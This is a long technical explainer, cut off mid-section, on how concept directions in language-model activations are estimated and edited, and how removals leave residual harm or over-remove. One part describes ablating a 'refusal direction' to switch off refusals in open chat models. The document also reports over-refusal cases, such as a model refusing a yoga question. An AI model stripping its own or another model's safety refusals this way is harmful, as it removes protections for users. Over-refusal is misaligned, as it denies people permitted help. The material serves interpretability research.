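# When the estimated direction for a harmful concept is only a proxy for it

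## Directions, concepts and the two ways a removal can fail

A neural network computes its output through long lists of intermediate numbers, and researchers can change its behaviour by editing those numbers while it runs. In a language model, such an edit can make the text less toxic or switch refusals on and off without retraining. Many of these edits act along a single direction, which researchers estimate from data. The property they want to change, such as the harmfulness of a request, is the *target concept*, and the direction they estimate is the *proxy direction*. The proxy direction may not match the target concept. For example, a direction estimated from violent and peaceful sentences may track the word "kill" better than it tracks violence. An edit along it can then leave part of the harm in place while damaging something harmless.

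### Activations and directions

Researchers call the intermediate numbers a model computes *activations*. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the *residual stream*. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector the model looks up for that token. Each layer then reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer's output stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it, so an edit at a single point can affect everything downstream.

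Here h is this vector at some token and layer. The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that a concept corresponds to a direction r in the space containing h, so that the dot product h·r measures how strongly the concept is present. The idea owes a lot to early word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". The hypothesis does not hold for every concept. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list counterexamples, including the days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle. The weaker claim that some concepts are linear is hard to refute. Lee, Canby and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity becomes definite only once someone fixes the model, the layer, the definition of the concept and the dataset.

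How a concept is defined can greatly affect how well a linear direction captures it. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a small model that other researchers had trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers that predicted from the activations whether a stone was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers had them distinguish "my stone" from "your stone" instead, accuracy rose to 99%. The model had a nearly perfect direction for the state of the board, but the black-or-white definition did not match it.

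Some concepts may have no correct direction. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested directions for 36 behaviours in a Llama 2 model and found them less reliable where examples with and without the behaviour overlapped along the estimated direction. Braun interprets this to mean that a straight line is too simple to capture how the model represents some behaviours.

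### Four ways to obtain a direction

The simplest recipe is the *difference-in-means direction*: average the activations on examples with the concept, average them on examples without it, and subtract.

r = mean(h | concept present) − mean(h | concept absent)

The recipe needs few labelled examples. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of steering methods, used 144 per concept, half with the concept and half without it. The recipe assumes that the two sets differ, on average, only in the concept. Features that vary independently of the label average out, but any other feature that correlates with the label becomes part of the estimated direction r.

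*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) gives an example of how a direction could be a proxy for the intended concept. Among simple statements placing a city in a country, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text, so a "truth" direction estimated from those statements alone could be largely a direction for plausible-sounding text. Inserting "not" into the statements changed the correlation to −0.63. Training on both sets therefore weakens the confound.

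A *linear probe* is a linear classifier trained on activations to predict a label. It scores an activation h as h·w and converts the score into a probability, and training adjusts the weights w until the probabilities fit the labels. The weight vector is then used as the direction. This requires the same kind of labels as a difference in means, but it also assumes that the vector that best separates the two groups points along the concept. Marks and Tegmark show how that assumption can fail even with clean labels. Suppose truth lies along one direction, and a second feature, unrelated to the label, lies along another that is not perpendicular to it. A logistic-regression probe tilts away from the second feature because this separates the examples better, so the probe detects truth well but its direction is slightly off from the truth direction. In their experiments, difference-in-means probes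 classified about as well as other probes, and the difference-in-means directions had more causal influence on the model's output.

A direction that detects a concept does not necessarily control it. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports seven ways of choosing a direction meant to raise a model's rate of correct answers, including probe weights, a difference in means and the gradient of a probe's score. None consistently raised that rate on held-out questions, though the evaluations were small.

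A third route uses the *gradient of a classifier's score* with respect to the activations, which is the direction in which a small step raises the score fastest. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) used it in *Plug and Play Language Models* to steer a language model towards a topic or sentiment. They also stepped the opposite way along a toxicity classifier's gradient to make text less toxic. They edited the vectors that the model's attention layers store about earlier tokens, taking 3 to 10 small steps per new token. If the classifier is a linear probe acting directly on h, its gradient always points along w, so this method gives the same direction as the probe. If further layers sit between the edited activations and the score, the direction changes from input to input. The method assumes that the classifier remains accurate for all the activations the steps produce, including those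 its training data never covered. Dathathri and colleagues warn that unchecked steps soon produce "fooling examples", and they added terms that hold the output close to the unedited model's.

The fourth source needs no concept labels for training. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. In the notation of Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, with h for the activation:

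a = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec a + b_dec

The first line computes a long vector a, whose entries σ keeps non-negative and mostly zero, and the second rebuilds an approximation ĥ of the original. Each entry of a is the activation value of one *SAE feature*, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction that feature writes to. A person or another language model later names the feature by looking at the texts on which it is active. People who edit a feature by name assume that the inputs that activate it also reveal its effect on the output, but Arad and colleagues found that the two seldom match.

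### Steering and ablation

Given a direction r of length one, there are two basic edits. *Steering* adds a multiple of it while the model runs:

h′ = h + αr

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes away from the concept. Every activation gets the same push. *Ablation* removes whatever component the activation has along r:

h′ = h − (h·r)r

With ablation, the size of the change depends on h, and afterwards h′·r is exactly zero. In two dimensions, with h = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), steering with α = 2 gives (5, 4) and ablation gives (0, 4). For an SAE feature, the usual edit is *clamping*, which sets the feature's activation to a chosen value; clamping to zero is the SAE version of ablation. Neither the steering formula nor the ablation formula depends on what r represents.

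The best-known use of both is by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They computed the difference in mean activations between harmful instructions from safety benchmarks and harmless ones from a general instruction dataset. The vector they kept is the *refusal direction*. They did this for 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

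The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Ablating the direction reduced refusals, and a separate safety classifier flagged many more of the answers as unsafe. Adding the direction had the reverse effect on 100 harmless instructions. One Gemma model, for example, refused to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Ablation seemed to have little effect on other abilities. Arditi and colleagues ran the edited models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic, and for all but two models the scores stayed within the error range of the originals. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Accuracy on it fell by between 1.0 and 3.5 points for the largest model in each family. Arditi and colleagues note that its questions on conspiracies and stereotypes are close to topics that models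 refuse.

That is strong evidence that the direction controls refusal, but much weaker evidence about what it represents. The harmful prompts in the contrast differ from the harmless ones in at least two ways, their harmfulness and the model's refusal, and the difference in means cannot separate these. Arditi and colleagues then chose among candidate vectors by their effect on refusal, so "refusal direction" describes what the vector does. They say it might stand for "harm" or "danger" or have no simple meaning. A *harmfulness direction* would separate harmful from harmless requests whether or not the model refuses them, and later experiments indicate that the two directions differ. Refusal may not be a single thing either. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 categories of refusal and found typical cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6, where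 1 would mean the same direction.

### Residual harm and over-removal

Suppose a forum wants to block violent messages, but its filter has learned to react to violent words, which are only a proxy for violence. It would let through the threat "It would be a shame if something happened to your shop" because none of the words are violent. It would also block "How can I kill a Python process?", a routine question about stopping a computer program, because it contains the word "kill".

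The veiled threat is an example of *residual harm*, the part of a harmful concept or behaviour that survives an intervention meant to remove it. (The term is unrelated to the residual stream.) The blocked programming question is an example of *over-removal*, the loss of harmless information or behaviour through an intervention aimed at a harmful concept. Over-removal that makes a model decline a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is usually called *over-refusal*. An intervention with high *specificity* changes only its target.

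Adjusting the filter's sensitivity does not help much. A stricter setting blocks more questions about processes before it catches a threat that contains no violent word, and a looser one lets through more of the open threats. Both errors come from the same mismatch, so changing the setting reduces one only by increasing the other.

The Python question comes from *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which contains 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, plus 200 unsafe counterparts made by small edits, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". With Meta's original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Röttger and colleagues attribute this to lexical overfitting, or oversensitivity to particular words. Those rates are from 2023, but the failure is easy to reproduce. *Refuse without Refusal*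 (2026), a study of how the wording of safety-training answers affects false refusals, includes a refusal of the same question.

### Three causes of failure

Suppose an intervention on a model's activations is meant to make the model refuse violent requests more firmly, but it also makes the model refuse the Python question. At least three things could have gone wrong, and each needs a different fix.

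The researcher may have a *wrong direction*. In that case, the violent training prompts contained "kill" more often than the peaceful ones, and r reflects that difference. Better-matched examples would correct the direction.

A removal can also fail because of *entanglement*, where the model's representations of two concepts overlap, so that changing one changes the other even when the researcher knows the target's direction exactly. Side effects of steering are common. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered each of three open models along directions for around 50 behaviours and had another model score the output on 67. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours they tested showed a significant side effect. The median side effect moved the score by 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for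 random directions.

The angle between two directions mostly doesn't predict these effects, and similarity between directions explained at most 23% of the variation. Part of the reason is that similarity is symmetric and the side effects often are not. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) tested this directly by subtracting from one behaviour's steering vector its whole component along another's. Steering with what remained could still bring out the other behaviour, so entanglement has to include interactions in later layers as well as shared directions at the point of the edit. Ong and colleagues built their directions from differences in means over contrasting prompts, so their figures may partly reflect wrong directions.

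The third cause is damage from pushing activations *outside their normal range*. The later layers learned to process the activations that real text produces, and an edit can create activations unlike any of them. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves a version of this. The possible prompts form a countable set, so they produce only countably many activations in a continuous space, and under mild assumptions a steered activation matches one of these with probability zero. However, the theorem concerns only exact matches, so it also counts a steered activation as unreachable when it is extremely close to a natural one and would not be expected to cause damage.

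Evidence of damage comes from varying the steering strength, α. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) steered two models and measured preference, the tendency towards the target concept, and utility, the ability to produce a coherent answer to the task. For a restaurant review, preference is whether the model leans towards praise, and utility is whether the review is readable. Preference rose roughly in proportion to α at first and then levelled off. Utility was highest near α = 0 and fell as α became more positive or more negative. Xu and colleagues explain the fall by distance from the region where activations normally lie. Their curves fit the data well, but the region is an assumption that they did not measure directly. Ablation can in principle cause the same problem if natural activations always have a sizeable component along r, because ablation sets that component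 to zero. For steering, at least, the remedy is a smaller α, even when the direction is perfect.

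## What removing a slightly wrong direction does

When a proxy direction is wrong, the angle between it and the target concept determines both the residual harm and the over-removal. Both can be derived in two dimensions.

### One angle, two failures

Let c be a vector of length one along the target concept, the harmfulness of a request, and let q be a vector of length one along a harmless feature, such as talk about computers. For now, c and q are perpendicular. The proxy direction leans from c towards q by an angle θ:

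r = cosθ c + sinθ q

An activation in this plane is a pair of numbers, the amount of c followed by the amount of q. A purely harmful state is (1, 0) and a purely harmless one is (0, 1). In this example, cosθ = 0.8, so sinθ = 0.6 and the proxy is r = (0.8, 0.6). This proxy is closer to its target than directions for different categories of refusal usually are to each other.

Ablation subtracts (h·r)r. For the harmful state h·r is 0.8, so the edit subtracts 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6). For the harmless state h·r is 0.6, so it subtracts 0.6 × (0.8, 0.6). The results are:

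(1, 0) → (0.36, −0.48)

(0, 1) → (−0.48, 0.64)

The squared length of the harmful state falls from 1 to 0.36² + 0.48² = 0.36, so 36% of the harmful signal remains. The squared length of the harmless state falls from 1 to 0.64, a loss of 36%. Both percentages equal sin²θ for any angle θ.

Ablation also gives the harmful request −0.48 of the computer feature, although the request had nothing to do with computers. The resulting vector is the same one that ablation would produce from an activation of (0, −0.75), which contains no harmfulness, because the two original activations differ only by a multiple of r. If later layers receive only this vector, their input is the same in both cases, so if the model still refuses the harmful request, it will also refuse the harmless one.

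Steering can remove all of the harmfulness from (1, 0) by subtracting 1.25r, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. The same push lowers the harmless feature by 1.25 × 0.6 = 0.75, which is tanθ. The harmful state ends at (0, −0.75). The harmless state moves from (0, 1) to (−1, 0.25) and loses most of its harmless content. Changing α changes both reductions but not their ratio. A fixed push also over-corrects an input with only half a unit of harmfulness, and Braun lists variation in the strength that inputs need as one possible reason steering vectors are unreliable.

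| Cosine between r and c | Angle θ | Harm surviving ablation, and harmless signal lost (sin²θ) | Harmless feature lost per unit of harm steered away (tanθ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8° | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| 0.80 | 37° | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 60° | 0.75 | 1.73 |

In a real residual stream with thousands of dimensions, the error in r need not point along one recognisable feature. Suppose it spreads evenly over 100 perpendicular harmless features. Each then has a cosine of only 0.06 with r and loses 0.36% of its squared length, too little to notice. The harmful concept still keeps 36% of its squared length. How much harm survives depends only on the angle between r and the true direction, but how visible the damage to harmless features is also depends on where the error points. If the violent examples all contain "kill", the error points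 largely at that word and the damage is concentrated there.

### Overlapping concepts

The derivation so far assumed that the harmful and harmless directions are perpendicular. A space of d dimensions can hold at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so if a model represents more than d concepts, some of their directions must overlap. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the example of three independent concepts in two dimensions, which cannot all be perpendicular, so changing one changes others.

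Now suppose the researcher knows the target exactly, so that θ = 0 and r = c, but c and q have a cosine of ρ. Ablation removes the harm completely, but it also removes part of q. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) points out that 1 − ρ² of q's squared length remains. With ρ = 0.6, the harmless feature loses 36%, as much as it lost to the wrong direction above. In this linear picture, losing part of a harmless feature suggests entanglement if no harm remains and a wrong direction if some does.

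Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, turn this kind of damage into a quantity. For a non-target feature with direction f, an edit from h to h′ changes the activation's alignment with f by f·(h′ − h). Collateral damage is the average of the square of that change over all non-target features:

E[(f·(h′ − h))²]

For steering, h′ − h is αr, so the damage equals α² times the average of (f·r)². It is zero only if every other feature is perpendicular to r. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the correlation between this quantity and accuracy was below −0.9 on six benchmarks. That supports the measure, although the damage grows with α² by definition, and stronger steering would probably lower accuracy anyway.

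A researcher can delete c and leave q unchanged by using an oblique projection instead of an orthogonal one, unless c and q lie on the same line. For example, if c = (1, 0) and q = (0.6, 0.8), then ρ = 0.6, and the map that sends (x, y) to (0.75y, y) sends c to zero and leaves q unchanged. But it also stretches (0, 1), which has length 1, into (0.75, 1), which has length 1.25. Samanta and colleagues prove that any linear map that deletes one direction and keeps the other must stretch some vector by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 1.25 here and about 7 when ρ = 0.99.

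*LEACE* (2023) uses an oblique projection to remove the information about a label that linear classifiers can use, while changing the activations as little as possible. Removing that information determines what the projection must delete but not where it sends everything else, and an orthogonal projection usually changes the activations more than necessary. However, LEACE minimises the average change, which does not guarantee that any particular harmless feature survives.

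Samanta and colleagues tested the worst case in small autoencoders that compress 16 input features into four numbers and reconstruct them. They placed two of the features, A and B, in exactly opposite directions. Across 30 such networks, before any edit, the output for B was higher for an input containing B than for one without it 85% of the time. Deleting B's direction lowered this to 50%, which is chance, but raised the reconstruction error for A from 0.020 to 0.046. LEACE did hardly better, with an error of 0.044.

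They also trained the networks to suppress B at the output without changing the internal representation. A's error stayed at 0.020, and B's output again ranked inputs at chance. Restoring a single number, the output's old bias term, brought the ranking back to 82%. The networks had kept the information about B, and sparing A was possible only because they had.

The researchers imposed this geometry on tiny networks. When they let training choose the directions, nearly opposite pairs appeared in 13 of 240 runs, and in 116 of 240 when A and B occurred together as rarely as the setup allowed. The overlap may be milder in a large language model. It is also not the only factor there, because later layers can add interactions that these formulas leave out.

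### Reading a concept and changing it

Training a classifier to detect harmful requests gives a researcher a direction that is good for reading harmfulness from a model's activations, but that direction may not be good for removing it. Neuroscientists encountered this problem with brain recordings years before anyone steered a language model.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, start with two sensors. One records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the other records only the heartbeat. The best way to read the brain signal is to subtract the second sensor from the first, which gives weights of (1, −1). The second sensor's weight is as large in magnitude as the first's, even though it records no brain signal, because it is needed to cancel the heartbeat.

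The numbers in their next example fit the angle formula. Two classes have average activations of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so the concept lies entirely along the first axis, (1, 0). The noise on the two axes is correlated. The first axis alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class label, and the second has almost none. The best linear classifier reaches a correlation of 0.92 with weights proportional to (1, 2). It puts twice as much weight on the second axis, which carries no information about the class, again because this cancels noise.

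The best possible linear classifier has the weight vector (1, 2), and the difference in means is (1, 0). The cosine between them is 1/√5, or about 0.45, so sin²θ is 0.8. Ablating the weight vector would therefore leave 80% of the squared difference between the classes and remove 80% of the squared length of the irrelevant axis. What remains would still have a correlation of 0.79 with the label. Ablating the difference in means removes the class difference entirely. Haufe and colleagues compare the mistake to that of a surgeon who uses classifier weights to decide where to cut, and who may cut the wrong areas and miss the right ones.

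In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) compared estimated concept directions with the true direction in image classifiers. To measure the true direction, they added an artificial concept to images, such as a printed timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and compared activations for the same image with and without it. They then estimated the direction with a linear classifier and with a difference in means. On all three datasets and at every layer they tested in one network, the linear classifier separated the images better, but the difference in means was closer to the true direction. Marks and Tegmark found much the same for truth in language models.

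A theoretical argument also supports using the difference in means, even when the labels are imperfect. EleutherAI's blog post *diff in means* considers a model that internally uses a concept related to the labelled one but not identical to it. The researcher doesn't know which direction the model uses, and assumes only that the model's own linear readout of its concept predicts the researcher's labels better than a constant guess would. Under that assumption, adding the difference in means always moves the readout the right way, while every other direction could move it the wrong way for some model. This guarantees only the sign of the effect. It doesn't limit the damage to harmless features or establish how much of the concept an ablation would remove.

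A concept might also have several directions. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) imagine a layer that adds information about the previous token to the current token's vector. If v is the direction for toxic content, the layer writes the previous token's toxicity along a different direction, Av, to keep the two separate. A probe trained on the last word of a prompt, often a harmless one like "the", could learn only Av. It would detect toxic prompts well, but subtracting Av from every token would leave v unchanged, and the current word's toxicity may matter more for what the model generates next. Wattenberg and Viégas call this a *predict/control discrepancy*. Their example is hypothetical but plausible for transformers, whose attention layers copy information between tokens.

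The mathematics of probes suggests a more basic reason to expect a mismatch. A probe's weight vector is a rule for scoring activations, which doesn't make it a sensible vector to add to them. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) defines a concept's direction separately for scoring activations and for editing them. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) shows what goes wrong when this distinction is ignored, for the final vectors that a model converts directly into probabilities. Adding the probe's weights to one of these vectors is the smallest edit that reaches a given probe score, as measured by ordinary distance, but ordinary distance is a poor measure of how much the model's predictions change.

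One experiment used a probe to steer an image-text model's representation of the caption "a photo of one cat" from cat towards dog. Partway along, the best-matching image became one of a cat and a dog together. A different path, chosen to change the other probabilities as little as possible, reached the dog images without this side effect. The result assumes a perfect probe, so the side effect came entirely from using a direction that detects a concept to change it. The result applies only to vectors that feed directly into the model's probabilities, and most steering takes place in earlier layers.

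In those earlier layers, a direction can describe a concept correctly and still have no effect when used for steering. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) examined 24 families of concepts and found layers where a concept was present in the activations but steering along the difference in means had no effect. In the Gemma and OLMo models it tested, steering worked only at late layers, where the model's output weights could decode the concept. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that a direction is wrong, because the layer may be wrong.

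### The wrong zero

Ablation sets h·r to zero. This makes sense if zero means "none of the concept", as it did in the two-dimensional example. In a real model, the zero vector has no such meaning, and typical activations are often far from it.

Suppose activations average 3 along r on harmless inputs and 5 on harmful ones. The concept accounts for the difference of 2. The other 3 units are common to ordinary text and may serve purposes unrelated to harm. Ablation sets the component along r to zero, so it removes 5 from the average harmful input and 3 from the average harmless one. A perfectly estimated direction would not prevent this, because the error is in moving the component to zero.

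Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, correct it by putting back the harmless average. (An *affine* function is a linear one plus a constant, and here the constant is the harmless average along r.) If m is the average activation on harmless inputs, the edit is:

h′ = h − (h·r)r + (m·r)r

Every input now ends at 3 along r. Harmful inputs drop by 2 on average. The average for harmless inputs stays the same, but individual ones still change. One that started at 4 drops by 1, and one that started at 2 rises by 1. If harmless inputs have a standard deviation of 0.5 along r, their mean squared change is 0.25 with this edit, compared with 9.25 for plain ablation.

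Marshall and colleagues added a further term, α times the difference between the harmful and harmless averages. Setting α = 0 moves every input to the harmless average along r, and setting α = 1 moves it to the harmful one. They applied this to the refusal direction in ten open models. When they asked Llama 3 8B for five things to keep in mind when considering a career change, it answered normally at α = 0. At α = 1 it refused, saying it couldn't give personal advice. The request was harmless in every other respect, so its position along r was enough to cause the refusal.

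The choice of zero point can matter. In a recurrent network called Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, plain ablation produced nonsense, while the version that restores the harmless average produced coherent text. Marshall and colleagues inspected the activations and concluded that ablation was far too strong an edit in that network, unlike in Llama 2. Arditi and colleagues saw little damage from ablation in their 13 models, so the problem seems to affect only some models.

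Restoring the average does not correct the error in the direction. It adds the same constant to every edited activation, so it cannot change the difference between harmful and harmless inputs. If r is off by an angle θ, a share sin²θ of that difference survives with or without the correction. Marshall and colleagues may have seen a sign of this in Llama 3 8B, where they got nearly complete control only by overshooting both averages, with α at −0.5 and 1.5. They suggest that the direction may be flawed or that ablation may not fully erase the information.

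### How many examples a removal needs

Even with perfect labels, a direction estimated from a limited number of examples will be off by some angle. *Detecting a Shift Is Not Enough* (Aimoldin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calculates how large this error is and how much of a concept survives removal because of it.

In their setup, activations come from two sources whose averages differ by a shift of length Δ in an unknown direction. The sources could be prompts with a concept and prompts without it. Within each source the activations vary equally in all d dimensions. The researcher has N pairs with the same content, one from each source. The difference within a pair is the shift plus random noise, with variance s² in every dimension. The researcher averages these differences and ablates the result, which is the difference-in-means direction. Everything then depends on d and on a signal-to-noise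 ratio:

κ = NΔ²/s²

To see why, measure the average difference in units where its noise has a variance of one per dimension. The shift then contributes κ to its expected squared length, and the noise contributes d. Turn the space so that the true shift lies along the first axis. The other d − 1 coordinates of the estimate are pure noise, and their share of its squared length is sin²θ, the same quantity as before. On average, the surviving share of the squared shift is:

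(d − 1) E[1/(d + 2J)]

Here J is a random whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean κ/2. J appears because the squared length of a signal plus Gaussian noise has the same distribution as the squared length of pure noise with 2J extra dimensions. Replacing 2J with its average, κ, gives (d − 1)/(d + κ). The exact value always lies between this slight underestimate and the simpler d/(d + κ), which is a slight overestimate.

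Aimoldin and colleagues also prove that no single linear map can leave a lower average residual than this in the worst case, if it is applied to both sources and its average change to the activations is small enough that it can delete only one direction. LEACE and two other standard methods delete exactly the same estimated direction, so they leave the same residual.

When d = 256 and κ = 128, a standard test at the 5% level has a 0.999 probability of detecting that the sources differ. But even the best removal of one direction leaves about two thirds (0.6652) of the squared shift, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 55 degrees between the estimated and true directions.

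Detection is much easier because it does not require knowing where the shift points. Noise alone gives the estimate a squared length of about 256, with a standard deviation of about 23, so a shift that adds 128 is more than five standard deviations above the noise average. Removal requires the direction itself, and the noise contributes twice as much to the estimate's squared length as the shift does. As the number of dimensions d grows, κ must grow like √d for detection but like d for removing a fixed share of the shift. Showing that harmful and harmless prompts produce reliably different activations therefore does not show that anyone can remove the difference.

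The formula also gives the number of pairs needed to reach a chosen surviving share. With d = 64 and a signal-to-noise ratio of one per pair, reducing that share to a half takes 63 pairs, and reducing it to a quarter takes 190. For a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions with the same ratio, the approximation gives about 4,100 and 12,300 pairs. Steering researchers often use far fewer, such as the 144 examples per concept in AxBench. But their concepts may produce much larger shifts, which would raise κ, so the comparison doesn't show that their directions are bad.

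Deleting more directions does little to make up for having too few examples. The data give one best estimate, and the rest of the shift is equally likely to lie along any direction perpendicular to it. Each further deletion is therefore a guess, and it removes only 1/(d − 1) of what the first one left. In the example with 256 dimensions, reducing the residual from two thirds to a half would require deleting about 65 directions, a quarter of the space. Doubling the number of pairs would achieve the same reduction with one deletion.

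Editing only when the estimate looks promising doesn't help much either. With d = 64 and κ = 32, the residual is 0.661. If a researcher repeated the whole estimation many times and acted only on the most promising one in 100,000, the residual would still be 0.549.

A poor method can do worse than this limit. In simulations with 32 dimensions and 32 pairs, Aimoldin and colleagues compared deleting the difference in means with one step of *iterative nullspace projection*, which trains a linear classifier and deletes its weight vector. Deleting the difference in means left 0.50 of the shift, while deleting the weight vector left 0.69, another case where a direction that is good for reading a concept is poor for removing it.

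These results assume Gaussian noise of equal size in all directions, a single shift, and examples that are independent of each other. The shared content of the pairs need not be Gaussian, though, and when the noise is uneven, the upper bound still holds if κ is based on the average noise. The edit removes only a difference in averages, so it cannot remove a concept that changes the spread of the activations rather than their average. Aimoldin and colleagues did not test language models. Their real data are recordings from people who slept wearing both a clinical brain monitor and a headband, and the task was to remove the difference between the two devices.

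In that experiment, each person gave many short recordings, but one person's recordings were not independent because they all shared that person's peculiarities. Removing a direction estimated from 128 recordings of a single person left 0.69 of the device difference in new people. About half remained when the recordings came from four people, and an eighth when they came from 32. With eight recordings from each of eight people, the test detected the difference 97% of the time, but about half of the difference remained after removal.

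Prompts written from one template probably share errors, as recordings from one person do. If a thousand harmful prompts all begin "How do I build a ___?", their average difference from harmless prompts includes the effect of that wording. This sampling error shrinks as the templates become more varied. Until then it mostly causes residual harm, because random error spreads over so many directions that no single harmless feature loses much. If the labels are confounded, more data makes the estimate converge on the wrong direction.

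## Classifiers that learn correlated features instead of the concept

A linear probe can learn the wrong direction for a concept even when every label is correct and it classifies every example correctly. In the brain-recording examples, a classifier put weight on an irrelevant measurement because doing so cancelled noise and raised its accuracy. *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can rely on irrelevant features even when they don't improve its accuracy.

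Kumar and colleagues consider a classifier with a main task, such as judging the sentiment of a tweet, and a concept that should not influence it, such as the author's race. They divide the classifier's representation into two blocks, z = [z_m, z_p]. The concept features z_p change when the concept in the input changes, and the task features z_m are the rest. They assume, in the probe's favour, that the two blocks share no coordinates, so there is no entanglement, and that z_p alone predicts the concept with 100% accuracy.

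### How a tilted boundary gains margin

The proof concerns *maximum-margin* probes, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. Logistic regression approaches the same boundary if the classes are separable and training continues long enough.

Suppose the concept is the harmfulness of a request and the task feature is whether it concerns computers. The training set has equal numbers of four kinds of request:

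| Request | Harmfulness, computers | Distance from boundary, weights (1, 0) | Distance from boundary, weights (0.8, 0.6) | Position after projecting out (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle hacking request (harmful) | (4, 3) | 4 | 5 | (0, 0) |
| Open threat (harmful) | (9, −3) | 9 | 5.4 | (4.68, −6.24) |
| Question about drug doses (harmless) | (−4, −3) | 4 | 5 | (0, 0) |
| Routine programming question (harmless) | (−9, 3) | 9 | 5.4 | (−4.68, 6.24) |

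A probe with weights (1, 0) uses only harmfulness and makes no mistakes. Its nearest examples are 4 units from the boundary. A probe with weights (0.8, 0.6) also makes no mistakes, but its nearest examples are 5 units away. That is the largest margin possible here, so a maximum-margin probe learns these weights, which point 37 degrees away from the concept. The tilt increases the margin because the difficult harmful requests are about computers and the difficult harmless ones are not. The easy requests move closer to the boundary but stay at least 5 units away.

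Half the harmful requests and half the harmless ones in the whole training set are about computers, so a researcher who checked for a correlation between harm and computers would find none. The difference in means would point exactly along the harmfulness direction. The probe is wrong because of the few examples nearest the boundary.

Kumar and colleagues prove this for any number of features. They start from the best probe that uses only concept features and look at the examples closest to its boundary. If the task features also separate the labels on those examples, a probe tilted slightly toward the task features has a larger margin. Tilting by a small angle φ reduces these examples' distance from the boundary in proportion to φ² but increases it in proportion to φ, so the gain exceeds the loss when φ is small enough. When the concept has only one feature, the condition is necessary as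 well as sufficient.

### Projecting again and again

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), mainly to keep attributes such as gender out of classifiers' decisions. Each round trains a linear probe on what the previous round left and ablates the probe's weight vector, as in the small-sample simulations, until no linear probe beats guessing the most common label. One projection is often too few because several directions can each carry part of the information.

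One test of INLP used word vectors for thousands of strongly male-associated and female-associated words. A linear classifier distinguished the two groups perfectly before INLP and with 49.3% accuracy after 35 rounds. A small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy, as the researchers expected, since INLP aims only to prevent linear classifiers from recovering it.

The last column of the table shows the result of the first round. The hacking request and the question about doses end at the same point, so no later component can distinguish them. The threat and the programming question stay far apart, so their difference in harmfulness remains. The projection also mixes the two features. The hacking request and the programming question both started with a computer value of 3, and they end with 0 and 6.24. A later component that reads only the computer feature gave both the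 same output before the projection, but now its output depends on harmfulness.

Kumar and colleagues prove that the first projection causes this mixing whenever the probe uses both kinds of feature. Later rounds cannot undo it, because a projection discards information. In the example, all four requests now lie on one line. A second probe would find that line, and projecting it out would send every request to (0, 0). A representation with more dimensions can survive more rounds, but each projection along a new direction shortens the vector, so enough rounds can destroy all the information in it. *Shielded Representations* (2023) identifies the same limitation and replaces the linear probe with a non-linear one, which avoids removing a whole dimension in each round.

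### Removing a concept the classifier never used

To test this on text, Kumar and colleagues trained main-task classifiers on examples that all had the same value of the concept. The concept doesn't help predict the main-task label in such data, so removing it should leave the predictions of these "clean" classifiers unchanged. They then ran INLP on datasets with different correlations between the main-task and concept labels. κ, their measure of correlation, is the share of examples on which the two labels agree, from 0.5 for no correlation to 1 for a perfect one.

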